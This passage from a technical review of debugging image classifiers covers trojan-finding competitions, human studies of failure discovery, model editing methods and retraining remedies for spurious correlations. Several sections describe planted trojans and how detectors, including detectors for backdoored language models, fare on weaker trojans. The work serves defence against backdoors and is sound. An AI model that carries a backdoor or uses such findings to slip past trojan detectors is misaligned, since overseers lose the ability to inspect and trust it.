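| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
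| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |

In two of its wrong guesses, SNAFUE seems to have found only ordinary associations with the target class: a barrel looks like a drum, and boxing gloves go with a punching bag. Tagade and Rumbelow had a similar difficulty with Prototype Generation, which changes an image's pixels to produce the target class. The method puts few constraints on the result, to avoid pictures that look sensible only because of the constraints. They found that the natural features of a class tended to hide the planted one, so they changed the objective to counter this and rewarded variety among the images.

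### Comparing the network with a clean one

The two entries that identified all four secret triggers removed ordinary associations another way, by comparing the faulty network with one that had no trojans. RFLA-Gen2 looked for classes that only the faulty network confused with the target.

TextCAVs, which came third in the survey, searches over words instead of images. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, train a linear map h that converts CLIP's vector for an image into the examined network's penultimate activations for the same image. Since CLIP puts text and images in one space, h can also convert a phrase. If t is CLIP's vector for a phrase and w holds the network's weights for a class, the class's sensitivity to the phrase is

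S = w · h(t).

A large positive value means moving the activations in the phrase's direction raises the score for the class. The calculation needs no pictures of the concept, so an engineer can type in "fork" and get an answer almost at once. For the competition, Nicolson had a language model list thousands of candidate concepts, computed S for each on both networks, and ranked them by the difference. "Barrel" should score highly for "drum" on both networks and so rank low, while "carrot" should score highly only on the faulty one.

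An engineer who has no clean copy could compare the network with another one trained on the same photographs, but the subtraction will hide any fault that the photographs caused, because both networks will have learned it. Comparing networks would be more useful to someone who fine-tunes a downloaded network and wants to know what the fine-tuning changed.

It isn't clear how much the clean network helped in the competition. Prototype Generation and FEUD each found three of the four triggers, and neither method's description includes a comparison with the clean network. A difference of one trigger is too small to show how much that comparison helps.

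Nicolson and colleagues also tested TextCAVs on chest X-rays, with a planted fault that resembled the chest-drain problem. They trained a network on data that excluded every patient who had atelectasis, a form of lung collapse, but no support device such as a tube or pacemaker. They ranked 5,000 sentences from radiologists' reports by the network's sensitivity to each one. Of the top 50 sentences for atelectasis, 44 mentioned support devices and only two described the condition. An engineer would probably notice this pattern even without a clean network for comparison. The AUC for atelectasis was 0.68 on ordinary test images but 0.81 on test images with the same bias, so the biased test set would have made the network look better than it was.

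For a network trained on the unaltered data, 13 of the top 50 sentences still mentioned devices. Nicolson and colleagues can't tell whether this was noise in the method or the network really was using the devices. The same uncertainty arises with any accidental fault.

### Accidental faults are harder

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that finding trojans may be much easier than real debugging, since a trojan tends to be a particularly strong association. The survey made the task easier still by giving people eight options, while an engineer has to think of the object unaided. The searches also started from the right target class and, where it mattered, the right source class. An engineer wouldn't know which of the 999,000 ordered pairs of ImageNet's 1,000 classes to examine.

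A trojan's strength may matter less for finding it than one might expect, at least when people know which class to look at. The chair trigger worked on only 17.6% of images, the lowest rate of all 16 trojans, but four of the five entries identified it.

Reese and colleagues provide more direct evidence on how a fault's strength affects the search. They optimised small patches against both trojaned and clean classifiers of traffic signs, then examined the patches that worked more than 80% of the time on the trojaned networks. Where the attacked class had a planted trigger, 73% of these patches produced the same wrong answer as the trigger, and most of them looked like it. Patches that had not recovered a trigger worked about equally well on clean and trojaned networks, but less reliably than the planted triggers, which almost always worked. The search thus tends to find strong planted faults,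 and has less to find in a clean network because its natural weaknesses are milder.

They also tested automatic detectors, programs that judge whether a network contains a trojan, on language models with weaker trojans. For question-answering models, the detectors did almost as well as before. A later test used larger language models. The four leading detectors had been perfect on strong trojans, but some did much worse on weaker ones, and the worst performed close to chance. That test included only 12 models with weaker trojans.

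The tools do less well when the planted fault is subtle. *Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) tested whether visualisation methods give different results for normal networks and for networks trained to behave abnormally. The methods detected starkly abnormal networks but were less reliable at detecting subtler ones. They also often failed to identify the inputs that caused the abnormal behaviour, such as images containing a spurious cue. So a visualisation may not lead an engineer to the cause, even with normal networks for comparison.

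The benchmark may also understate how well simpler methods work. Casper and colleagues assumed that the engineer has no data containing the trigger, but some ordinary photographs contain forks. If forks are as common in ImageNet's 50,000 validation images as they were among the relabelled training images, about 33 of those images contain one, and the faulty network would label about ten of them as cicadas. Someone who looked through the photographs that the network wrongly labelled "cicada" might notice the forks in a few minutes. This wouldn't work for the smiley emoji or the jaguar's coat, the cases that best justify synthesising images.

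### How people do on real errors

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) studied people looking for faults that nobody had planted. They tested two slice discovery methods, Domino and the similar PlaneSpot, rather than attacks. The study used a ResNet-18 trained to detect objects in everyday scenes and covered five classes: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli.

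Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of 20 photographs and wrote down what kind of picture they thought the network did badly on. Some groups came from the two methods, and others were random samples of the network's errors. Johnson and colleagues then found up to 40 new photographs that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on those photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the class.

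| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions | Photographs matching the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. These percentages can't be compared with those from the trojan survey, because a trojan has one right answer, while in this study any description of a real weakness counted as correct. People found one about a third of the time from random errors alone.

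The right-hand column matters because researchers had often judged such tools by whether people could describe the groups. In this study, how well a description fitted its group was almost no guide to whether it was correct. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for the two methods overall. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the method chose the photographs partly for being errors. For example, the network might miss the giraffe in most of a group's 20 photographs of giraffes behind fences, but it may do well on hundreds of other photographs like them.

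SNAFUE selects its images in a similar way, so someone still has to test its suggestions on new images, such as new pictures of cats.

People also disagreed about what they saw. Three participants described each group that the two methods produced. All three descriptions were equivalent for only 25% of the groups, and all three were different for 30%. If one engineer's interpretation of a set of patches is equally unreliable, a single research team's published interpretation may be one of several that fit the images. Asking several people and testing each of their guesses on new images would help.

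Johnson and colleagues had to drop 44 of the 180 descriptions because they could find fewer than 15 matching photographs for each. Some of these may have described real but rare failures, which they could have tested with generated images. No study seems to have evaluated feature-level patches by collecting open-ended descriptions of accidental faults and checking them on new photographs.

### Use on deployed systems

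There is little evidence from deployed systems. AdaVision's users found that Google's commercial detector missed stop signs partly covered in snow, but they searched through real photographs rather than using a synthetic attack. In 2023, Casper and colleagues wrote that interpretability tools had identified previously unknown bugs in comparatively few cases. In the competition report a year later, Casper and colleagues still listed real-world problems as future work. No published account seems to describe a feature-level attack that exposed an accidental fault in a deployed product and led its owner to fix it. Companies may run such tests without publishing them.

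TrojAI's researchers had far more resources than most groups, and their detectors could often distinguish trojaned networks from clean ones. But a detector usually outputs only the probability that a network contains a trojan, which isn't enough for an engineer to repair it. Reese and colleagues' list of remaining research includes methods that present their findings in a form people can interpret.

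## Can a failure be removed by editing the model?

Once an engineer knows that a network labels bird feeders "hummingbird", they can collect better photographs and retrain it. Model editing takes less work. It changes a few of the network's weights, or one of its internal signals, to alter one behaviour while leaving the others roughly as they were. Editing a middle layer can make the network treat one thing as another, and editing the last layer can subtract what a spurious feature adds to a class score.

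### Rewriting a prediction rule

*Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) adapts a method previously used to edit GANs. In one case, an ImageNet classifier recognised vehicles on roads but did noticeably worse on vehicles in snow. The edit makes one layer respond to snow as it already responds to road.

At each position in an image, the layer receives a vector k from the layer below and multiplies it by a weight matrix W to produce a vector v (leaving out the nonlinear step that follows). The method treats the layer as a memory, in which k is a key and v is the value stored under it. To store a new value under the key for snow, the editor proceeds as follows:

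1. Take a photograph x of a vehicle on a road, and give the road the texture of snow with a style-transfer model. Call the result x′.
2. Run both images through the network. At each altered position, record the key from x′ (snow) and the value from x (road).
3. Change the weights so that the layer turns the snow keys into the road values.

The third step solves

minimise Σ ‖v*ᵢⱼ − W′k*ᵢⱼ‖ over Λ, subject to W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹d)ᵀ,

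where:

- The sum runs over the altered positions (i, j).
- k*ᵢⱼ is the snow key at a position, and v*ᵢⱼ is the road value.
- W holds the old weights and W′ the new ones.
- d is the main direction that the snow keys share (their top eigenvector).
- C is the sum of kkᵀ over keys from other images. It records which directions the network's ordinary keys use most.
- Λ is a vector, and the only thing the search can choose.

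The change to W is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, so it has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero change can have. For any key k, the edit adds (dᵀC⁻¹k)Λ to the layer's output. The scalar dᵀC⁻¹k is large for keys that resemble snow and small for others.

The matrix C limits how much the edit changes the layer's output for ordinary images. Suppose a layer's keys have two coordinates, d = (0.8, 0.6), and ordinary images use the first coordinate so heavily that C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C⁻¹d = (0.008, 0.6). The output for a snow key of (0.8, 0.6) moves by 0.366Λ, and the output for an ordinary key of (1, 0) moves by 0.008Λ, about 1/46 as much. Without C, the two outputs would move by Λ and 0.8Λ, so the edit would affect ordinary images almost as much as snowy ones.

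### What the edits fixed and what they cost

The snow edit used a single synthetic example, and it reduced errors on real photographs of vehicles in snow from Flickr. However, it could harm accuracy on classes that usually appear in snow, such as skis. On 246 ImageNet photographs containing snow, accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a difference of three photographs. This overall drop is small, but accuracy on a single class could have fallen much further.

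In a larger test, Santurkar and colleagues used style transfer to alter many other concepts, for example by giving mountains autumn colours. Edits made with three examples often lowered the error rate by more than 20 percentage points on classes that the examples did not include. However, the same style-transfer process produced both the examples and the test pictures, so this result is weaker evidence about real photographs than the snow case.

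They also rejected any edit that reduced overall accuracy by more than 0.25%. On a test set of 50,000 images with 50 per class, this limit allows 125 extra errors, so an edit could in principle misclassify every image in two classes and still pass.

Fine-tuning on the same examples generalised less well to other classes than rewriting did. One likely reason is that fine-tuning uses class labels and the rewriting objective does not. Santurkar and colleagues also edited CLIP so that it would ignore a note saying "iPod". Fine-tuning CLIP instead on one picture of a teapot with such a note could teach it that the note means "teapot". The rewriting objective only trains the layer to treat the written note like a blank one, so it gives CLIP no label to associate with the note.

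In *Edit at your own risk*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) changed the weights with a low-rank update that did not use the theory of keys and values. They suggest that some of rewriting's success comes from keeping the change low-rank rather than from the theory.

### Subtracting a spurious component

SpuFix, the correction that Neuhaus and colleagues developed with Spurious ImageNet, works on the class scores. It builds on their split of a robust ResNet-50's score for class k into contributions α_l(x), one for each visual theme. After people have marked some themes as spurious, SpuFix replaces the score f_k(x) with

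f_k(x) − Σ max(α_l(x), 0),

where the sum runs over the spurious themes of class k. Suppose that a photograph of a bee on a feeder scores 9 for "hummingbird", 4 of which come from the feeder, and 7 for "bee". The correction lowers "hummingbird" to 5, and the network now answers "bee".

SpuFix's formula does not change negative contributions. A photograph with less of the feeder theme than the average hummingbird picture still gets a lower hummingbird score for that reason, so SpuFix does little to help the model recognize hummingbirds far from any feeder. It can only lower a class's score, so it is useful for reducing false positives.

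To apply SpuFix to another classifier, Neuhaus and colleagues look for a matching direction b in that classifier's features. With ψ̃(x) for the features weighted by class k, they compute

b ∝ Σ (ψ̃(x_s) − average of ψ̃) · α_l(x_s)

over the training images x_s of the class, and scale b to length one. This is the direction that varies most closely with the robust model's feeder theme. Finding it takes no new labels and no retraining. It will also pick up anything else that tends to accompany feeders in those photographs, such as a garden background.

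| Model | ImageNet accuracy, before and after | Mean AUC on Spurious ImageNet, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.4%, 56.8% | 0.630, 0.763 |
| ResNet-101 | 82.8%, 82.8% | 0.748, 0.795 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet only | 84.8%, 84.8% | 0.803, 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1%, 87.1% | 0.882, 0.907 |
| BEiT-L/16 | 88.6%, 88.6% | 0.921, 0.927 |
| ViT-L/14 CLIP | 88.2%, 88.2% | 0.912, 0.914 |

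SpuFix closes 36% of the gap to a perfect AUC of 1 for the robust model, 8% for ConvNeXt-L and 2% for the CLIP model. Neuhaus and colleagues reasonably recommend it for any ImageNet model because it adds almost no overhead, but it leaves most of the problem in place on the strongest models.

The photographs in Spurious ImageNet ranked highly on α_l, the same quantity that SpuFix removes, so testing on them could overstate how well the method works. Neuhaus and colleagues report a separate check in which the improvement did not depend on how they had collected the photographs. Even with a better AUC, the corrected model may still label a photograph of a feeder "hummingbird".

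### When does an edit work?

*Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* (2024) points out that rewriting a model requires knowing in advance the new concept, its location in the image and the concept that should replace it, and proposes a method that needs none of these. A copy-paste attack could supply all three. If someone pastes a traffic light beside a bee, the traffic light is the new concept, its location is known, and the original photograph shows what was there before. It is less clear which region to edit when the failure depends on the viewpoint or the overall colour.

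The named feature also has to be one that the model uses. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* gives an example from a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars. Of the automatically named candidate features, the one that dominated the photographs was "trains", which does not help tell the two classes apart. The researchers therefore edited images along each feature's direction and ranked the directions by how often the edit changed the classifier's answer.

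The researchers found a shortcut named "tracks", but the edited pictures showed that it responded to a central view down a receding track, not to rails in general. Two other features, "bin" and "travelling", changed the body of the car, which is legitimate evidence. An engineer who suppressed features by name might well have removed both. The researchers repaired the tracks shortcut by fine-tuning the classifier, and its average accuracy over the groups with and without tracks rose from 96.4% to 97.2%.

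Even a feature correctly identified as spurious may help the model classify some images. Neuhaus and colleagues found that several of the errors SpuFix added to the robust model were in classes such as "puck" and "balance beam", where cropping often leaves the object out of the test picture. The model had been classifying these pictures correctly from the surroundings. They consider losing such answers rather a good thing, and they are right if the goal is diagnosis, but a company that cares only about its error rate on similar photographs might disagree.

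A spurious feature can also share a direction with a useful one. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) warns that suppressing such a direction distorts the useful feature too, and proposes correcting the model only for images that meet set conditions. For example, the system may use an attribution method to check whether the artefact affected the prediction, and rerun part of the network with the correction only if it did. Adebayo and colleagues found that attribution maps often highlight a tag the model ignores, and this check would have the same weakness. SpuFix uses a simpler rule, changing only the affected class and only when the spurious feature's contribution is positive.

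### Side effects on unusual images

Brown and colleagues tested edited models on images unlike those used for the edit. They used a VGG16, a vision transformer and CLIP, repeated the snow and style-transfer tasks, and included several kinds of fine-tuning. They defined two penalties:

- The original-task penalty is the edited model's accuracy on altered ImageNet images minus the unedited model's accuracy on the same images. The alterations include blur and other corruptions.
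- The editing-task penalty is the edited model's accuracy on altered versions of the images it was supposed to fix, minus its accuracy on the unaltered versions.

After editing a model to recognize vehicles in snow, Brown and colleagues tested whether it had become worse at recognizing blurry dogs and whether the repair still worked on blurry vehicles in snow. The results were poor on both tests for all the editing methods, and they conclude that editing nearly always makes a model less robust.

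The first penalty supports that conclusion. The second is weaker evidence because it doesn't include a comparison with an unedited model. Almost any classifier does worse on blurry pictures, so we would expect a negative value even if the edit were as robust as the rest of the model.

The damage depended on the method and the layer. Edits to different layers could fix about as many errors but leave the model with different levels of robustness, so an engineer who chooses a layer by accuracy alone may pick one that makes the model less robust. Brown and colleagues also found a way to limit the damage that takes little compute. They fine-tuned a single layer, then used the weights (1 − α)W + αW′, with α between 0 (the old model) and 1 (the edited one). This preserved more robustness than fine-tuning the whole network and mixing its weights in the same way. They showed this on CLIP with tasks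 such as reading digits and estimating distances, so how well it removes a spurious feature is still unknown.

### Edits through sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so switching it off removes too much. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them by rewriting a layer's activations x as

x ≈ Σ f_j(x) n_j + b,

where each n_j is a fixed direction, b is a constant vector, and training pushes most of the coefficients f_j(x) to zero. An editor can then set one coefficient to zero while the model runs, without changing any weights.

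In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) suppressed features for blonde hair when CLIP classified gender in celebrity photographs, features for land and water backgrounds in *Waterbirds*, and features for written words under typographic attack. They report better performance on all three tasks, with the largest benefit in the middle layers, and claim the best defence against typographic attacks at the time.

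They also measured how many features can be used for control. They turned each feature up to a very high value and scored how the probabilities changed over a vocabulary of several thousand words. A feature that moves all the probability evenly onto n words scores about 1/n, so their threshold of 0.1 corresponds to about ten words. In one late layer, 1,322 of 12,000 features (11%) met the threshold. Individual neurons met it at a similar rate, but there are far fewer of them. A sample of a quarter of the features covered about 550 concepts, while a quarter of the neurons covered about 50.

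These figures are only indirect evidence about repair, because they measure the effect of turning a feature up, whereas a repair turns it down. CLIP may also represent the same spurious cue in several features, in which case removing one would change little. As Joseph and colleagues acknowledge, the score also does not reflect meaning, so a feature that equally promotes "carrot" and "organization" scores as well as one that equally promotes two related words. The results on the three tasks support the method better, though in all three the researchers knew beforehand which feature to remove.

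### Tests of recent editors

Newer weight edits better protect behaviour that should stay the same. *X-Edit* (2026), a method for medical vision transformers, restricts the weight change Δ to the null space of a set of anchor samples. This means Δk = 0 for any activation k from an anchor, so the edited layer gives the same output for that anchor as before. The matrix C in the earlier method only keeps changes in the output small. But X-Edit's guarantee covers only the anchors and linear combinations of their activations, and each new independent anchor further limits the weight changes available for the repair.

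Tests for side effects have also become stricter. Researchers call an edit local if it leaves unrelated answers unchanged. *ReasonEdit* (2026), which edits vision-language models to fix real errors, tests locality on 100 random questions that the model had answered correctly and on 100 more worded much like the edited questions. The second set is a harder test, just as photographs of skis are a harder test of the snow edit than photographs of teapots. *Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing* (2025) reports that editing remains largely confined to research, and that deployed systems more often correct a model by giving it retrieved documents or a separate memory. It attributes this mainly to inadequate tests of locality.

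*Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (2026) also automates the diagnosis. An AI agent receives a faulty vision model without being told what is wrong, and has to find the fault and edit the weights. It did far better than remedies that need no diagnosis, such as fine-tuning, on most faults in classifiers and a segmentation model. On an object detector, it repaired only two faults, both in the format of the output. These were deployment faults, a category that includes mismatched colour handling between software libraries. Such faults often have a definite correct setting to restore, whereas a learned association between feeders and hummingbirds does not.

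The case against fine-tuning is less settled than early comparisons suggested. *X-Edit* repeats the usual objection that fine-tuning a model on its errors makes it forget what it knew. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025), a study of language models with up to 72 billion parameters, argues that fine-tuning looked weak because researchers had implemented it badly. A corrected version that tunes carefully chosen weights outperformed the leading editing methods, even with 100,000 edits. This may not hold for image classifiers, but a new editing method for them should outperform well-implemented fine-tuning before anyone prefers it.

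## Does retraining on new or reweighted data repair the failure?

An engineer can try to repair a failure by changing the training data and letting ordinary training set the model's weights. For example, if a classifier labels bees on feeders "hummingbird", the engineer can make the few such pictures in the training set count for more, or add new ones with the right label. Either change can greatly raise accuracy on these pictures, but it may lower accuracy on others, and the retrained model may start relying on a different shortcut.

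### Giving the rare pictures more weight

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, so a group that makes up 5% of the data has little influence on the result. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the loss of the worst group:

minimise over θ: max over g of E[ℓ(θ; x, y)], with (x, y) drawn from group g.

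Here θ is the network's weights and ℓ is its loss on one image. A group, such as hummingbirds without feeders, usually combines a class with the presence or absence of a spurious feature.

The objective is to minimize the highest group loss, which is the same as minimizing the loss on the worst possible mixture of the groups. For example, if two groups have losses of 0.1 and 1.5, an even mixture has a loss of 0.8, but the worst mixture consists entirely of the second group and has a loss of 1.5.

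A large network may memorise the small group's training images and still misclassify new ones. Sagawa and colleagues found that the gap between training and test loss on the worst group stays large unless training includes enough regularisation, which discourages memorising. Wrong labels are another problem. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), if one group has many wrong labels, either its loss stays high or the network memorises the errors.

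Raising the worst group's accuracy can lower the average, as in this invented example:

| | Share of images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common group | 95% | 97% | 93% |
| Rare group | 5% | 40% | 80% |
| All images | 100% | 94.2% | 92.4% |

In 10,000 images, the repaired model gets 200 more right in the rare group and 380 more wrong in the common one. An engineer who looked only at overall accuracy would reject this repair. The right choice depends on how serious each kind of error is and how common the rare group will be in use. With these accuracies in each group, the repaired model has higher overall accuracy once the rare group exceeds about 9% of the images.

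Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed a remedy that takes less compute, deep feature reweighting (DFR). It retrains only the last layer of a trained network, using a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. They argue that ordinary training already teaches a network the core features, but the last layer gives too much weight to the spurious ones.

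Whether retraining repairs the failure seems to depend on what the earlier layers have learned. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) compared retraining the last layer with retraining the whole network, using edited images rather than balanced groups. On pictures of birds, with a network pretrained on ImageNet, retraining only the last layer gave 95.7% accuracy on the worst group, close to the 98.2% from retraining everything. On pictures of cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts, and a network trained from scratch, retraining the last layer gave 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for the whole network. The frozen layers had never learned to represent the animals properly, so the new last layer had few useful features to draw on.

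Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined DFR on data that included medical images in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They concluded that DFR can improve accuracy on the worst group but that the model remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

GroupDRO and DFR both require images labeled by group, so someone must first identify the spurious feature. A semantic attack could do this. Both methods also need examples of the rare group. If every hummingbird in the data is at a feeder, reweighting can't add images of hummingbirds elsewhere.

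### Adding images that break the association

Augmentation means adding altered or generated images to the training data. To break a false association, the images should show the class without the spurious feature, or the feature without the class. People can also collect real photographs. Gao and colleagues did this, and improved a classifier by fine-tuning it on failures found with AdaVision.

ALIA (automated language-guided image augmentation), which Dunlap and colleagues published in 2023, edits training images with a diffusion model and keeps their labels. According to *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024), a captioning model describes sample images from the setting where the classifier will be used, and GPT-4 summarises the captions into a list of settings that don't mention the class. The diffusion model uses these settings as prompts.

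ALIA was tested on *Waterbirds*, among other datasets. *A Survey on Data Augmentation in Large Model Era* (2024) reports that its class-balanced accuracy was 7% better than that of other augmentation methods, with similar accuracy on images like the original training data. In overall accuracy, it beat everything except a baseline that added real data. Real photographs of the missing combination are probably the better choice if an engineer can get them.

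ALIA doesn't use the classifier's mistakes to guide its edits, so it might put hummingbirds in forests and beside lakes while leaving the feeders in every picture. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* uses feedback from the model to refine the prompts, and reports better results than ALIA with fewer images. A feature-level attack could provide similar feedback, since the feature it reveals can be added directly to a prompt.

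### Editing one component at a time

Disentangled diffusion autoencoders (DiDAE) combine the search for a spurious feature with the retraining. Researchers in Berlin introduced them in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* and extended them later in 2026 in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*. One of their tests used a classifier that detects blond hair in celebrity photographs. In 98% of its training pictures, the blond people were women and the others were men, so the classifier learned to use gender. The extended version works as follows:

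1. Pass a photograph through a pretrained network such as CLIP, whose weights stay fixed, to get a vector z.
2. Write z as the average vector plus a sum of components, Σ c_k v_k. Each direction v_k ideally stands for one property, such as hair colour or gender. The directions can come from labelled attributes, from the directions in which the vectors vary most, or from a sparse autoencoder.
3. Fit a linear function P(z) = w · z + b to the classifier's scores. The sign of w · v_k shows whether more or less of component k would push the picture towards the other class.
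4. Change that component alone: z′ = z + (c′_k − c_k)v_k. The new value c′_k is the highest or lowest that the component takes in a set of validation images, whichever lies in the right direction.
5. Turn z′ back into a picture with a diffusion model. The model starts from a noise code recovered from the original photograph, which preserves details that z does not determine, such as pose and layout.
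6. Discard the picture if the classifier's answer has not changed or if the picture looks unlike the rest of the data.
7. Ask a teacher, which can be a person or another classifier, whether the true class has changed. If it has, discard the picture. If it hasn't, add the picture to the training set with its original label.
8. Fine-tune the classifier on the enlarged set.

An edit along the gender direction might turn a blond woman into a blond man and change the classifier's answer to "not blond". The hair is still blond, so the picture enters the training set with the label "blond". If the edit had darkened the hair, "not blond" would have been correct, and the teacher would reject the picture. The method therefore trains on successful semantic attacks and discards legitimate counterfactual explanations.

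The first version used a different step, −2(w · z)/(w · v_k), which exactly reverses the linear score when b is zero. If a component hardly affects the score, w · v_k is close to zero, so the step becomes very large and can go outside the range of images the decoder can draw. Limiting each component to values found in real images makes this less likely.

DiDAE is fast because it needs no gradient search for each picture. On an A100 GPU, it made about 14 counterfactual faces per second, while the strongest gradient-based method made about one every 50 seconds. A repair used 800 counterfactuals for training and 200 for validation.

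The first version compared repairs by average group accuracy, the unweighted mean of the accuracies on all groups. The test sets had 1,000 images each. In the *Square* task, the classifier judges the brightness of a small square, and the background's brightness is the spurious feature.

| Repair | *Square* | Blond hair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 74.3% |
| GroupDRO | 61.3% | 73.0% |
| DFR | 52.1% | 77.5% |
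| DiDAE | 91.9% | 78.3% |

The result on the synthetic squares is impressive, but on real faces DiDAE beat DFR by only 0.8 points, a difference too small to mean much on 1,000 photographs. The extended version reports a 35.5% reduction in the remaining group error on the faces, averaged over four runs, but it compares DiDAE with GroupDRO and DFR only on the squares and on photographs of crocodiles and lizards. On the animals, average group accuracy rose from 57% to 64%, so the repaired classifier was still wrong about a third of the time.

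DiDAE had an advantage over reweighting in a test on tissue slides. In every training image, the tumour label could be predicted from the hospital, so there were no exceptions to weight more heavily. DiDAE created images that broke this pattern and reduced the group error by 35%, although the reduction varied a lot between runs.

The teacher in most of these experiments was a classifier trained on data without the spurious correlation, which an engineer with a faulty model is unlikely to have. A person can instead judge each direction once, from a collage of before-and-after pictures. On the squares, this worked as well as using the classifier. On the faces, a single run with a person as the teacher removed 20.9% of the error, compared with 32.7% with the classifier. The person did worse because some directions changed more than one property, and the person had to accept or reject all the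 pictures for a direction together.

Removing the spurious direction from the vectors, as some editing methods do, worked less well than retraining with counterfactuals. For a linear classifier on CLIP's features, it removed 22.6% of the group error on blond hair, compared with 70.6% for retraining. The Berlin researchers think this is because a counterfactual picture changes every direction along which CLIP represents gender, including those nobody has found.

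### Training on the attacks themselves

In the project that produced the bee and the traffic light, Casper and colleagues also tried adversarial training on feature-level attacks. They chose five pairs of similar classes, such as frying pans and woks, and separately tested patches, region attacks and attacks on the generator's channels. For each combination, they made 1,024 images, half from each class and half carrying an attack. Both classes included attacked images, so the network could not use the presence of a patch alone as a clue.

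After training, the network's accuracy at telling the two classes apart rose by an average of 42 percentage points. The gain was 60 points for patches, 32 for region attacks and 33 for channel attacks.

The largest gain was 69 points, for patches on scuba divers and snorkels, so accuracy started at 31% or lower. Half of the training images carried no attack and should have been fairly easy, so the figures probably refer to the attacked images alone. If so, they don't show whether the network got worse on clean images.

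Casper and colleagues don't report testing a network trained on one kind of attack against another kind, or making new patches against the retrained network, as an attacker would do next. The network clearly learned to resist the attacks it was trained on, but this may not have corrected the underlying association. A good test would have been to paste natural objects into new photographs and compare the network's outputs before and after retraining.

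### When one shortcut replaces another

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, showed that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on others. They found this on ImageNet and on UrbanCars, a dataset of car images in which the background and a second object both correlate with the class.

Just Train Twice, a reweighting method, trains one model, then a second with extra weight on the images that the first got wrong. In Alavi's comparison, it removed the accuracy gap caused by an unusual background on *UrbanCars* but widened the gap caused by an unusual second object to 16.4 points.

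Alavi explains the effect with a simple linear model. Each cue agrees with the label in a fraction ρ of the training images. When the cue agrees in a new image, it adds log(ρ/(1 − ρ)) to the score for the true class, and when it disagrees, it subtracts the same amount. The model classifies the image correctly if the total is positive. In a hypothetical set of bird pictures, the background agrees with the class 95% of the time, a watermark 90% and the bird's visible features 85%. These cues add or subtract about 2.9, 2.2 and 1.7.

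| Picture | Score before | Score after retraining on random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Only the watermark is misleading | 1.7 + 2.9 − 2.2 = 2.4 | 1.7 − 2.2 = −0.5 |
| Both are misleading | 1.7 − 2.9 − 2.2 = −3.4 | 1.7 − 2.2 = −0.5 |

In the first row, the background had offset the misleading watermark. Once the model learns to ignore backgrounds, the watermark outweighs the bird and the model gets the picture wrong, even if it relies on the watermark no more than before. In the second row, the score improves but stays negative. Alavi proves that in this model worst-group accuracy never falls as training covers more shortcuts, although accuracy on other groups can.

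Alavi then tested the idea on real birds pasted onto real scenes, some with a watermark. After training on edited backgrounds, accuracy on pictures with only a misleading watermark fell from 97.3% to 93.5%, and after training on edited watermarks, accuracy on pictures with only a misleading background fell from 91.9% to 86.2%. The worst group's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with edited backgrounds, 85.8% with edited watermarks and 98.2% with both. Either repair was therefore worth making, but an engineer who checked only the background would have missed that the watermark had become a bigger problem.

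The losses can be much larger when there are more shortcuts. In an experiment with pictures of cats and dogs, Alavi planted eight shortcuts and retrained the network to ignore four of them. On pictures where only the other four could mislead the network, accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points.

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* proposes Last Layer Ensemble, a method for reducing a model's reliance on several shortcuts at once. Finding all the shortcuts is a separate problem. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, points out that the usual evaluations mainly confirm that a model avoids known shortcuts, but do not show that it uses meaningful features instead.

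### Bad edits and generator artefacts

Retraining on edited pictures can also introduce new errors. If an edit changes the true class but the picture keeps its old label, the model learns the wrong answer. Alavi simulated this by replacing the bird with one of the other class in 5% of the edited pictures. When the edits covered backgrounds but not watermarks, accuracy on the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. A rate of 5% is realistic, since people judged the label implausible for about that share of LANCE's edited photographs. But LANCE's errors did not consistently swap one class for another, so they would probably do less damage.

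Alavi's own method, PEEL, is designed to catch such edits. It compares each candidate edit's effect on the model's score with the effect of edits known to be irrelevant. It then audits a sample of each influential kind of edit, retrains on the kinds that pass, and repeats the search until no candidate has a significant effect. The audit rejected the bird swaps because all 50 in the sample were bad.

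An edit can also change too little. The table shows accuracy on the worst-performing group in Alavi's comparison. The exact edits use each dataset's own components, such as a replacement background, and the generated edits come from a diffusion model.

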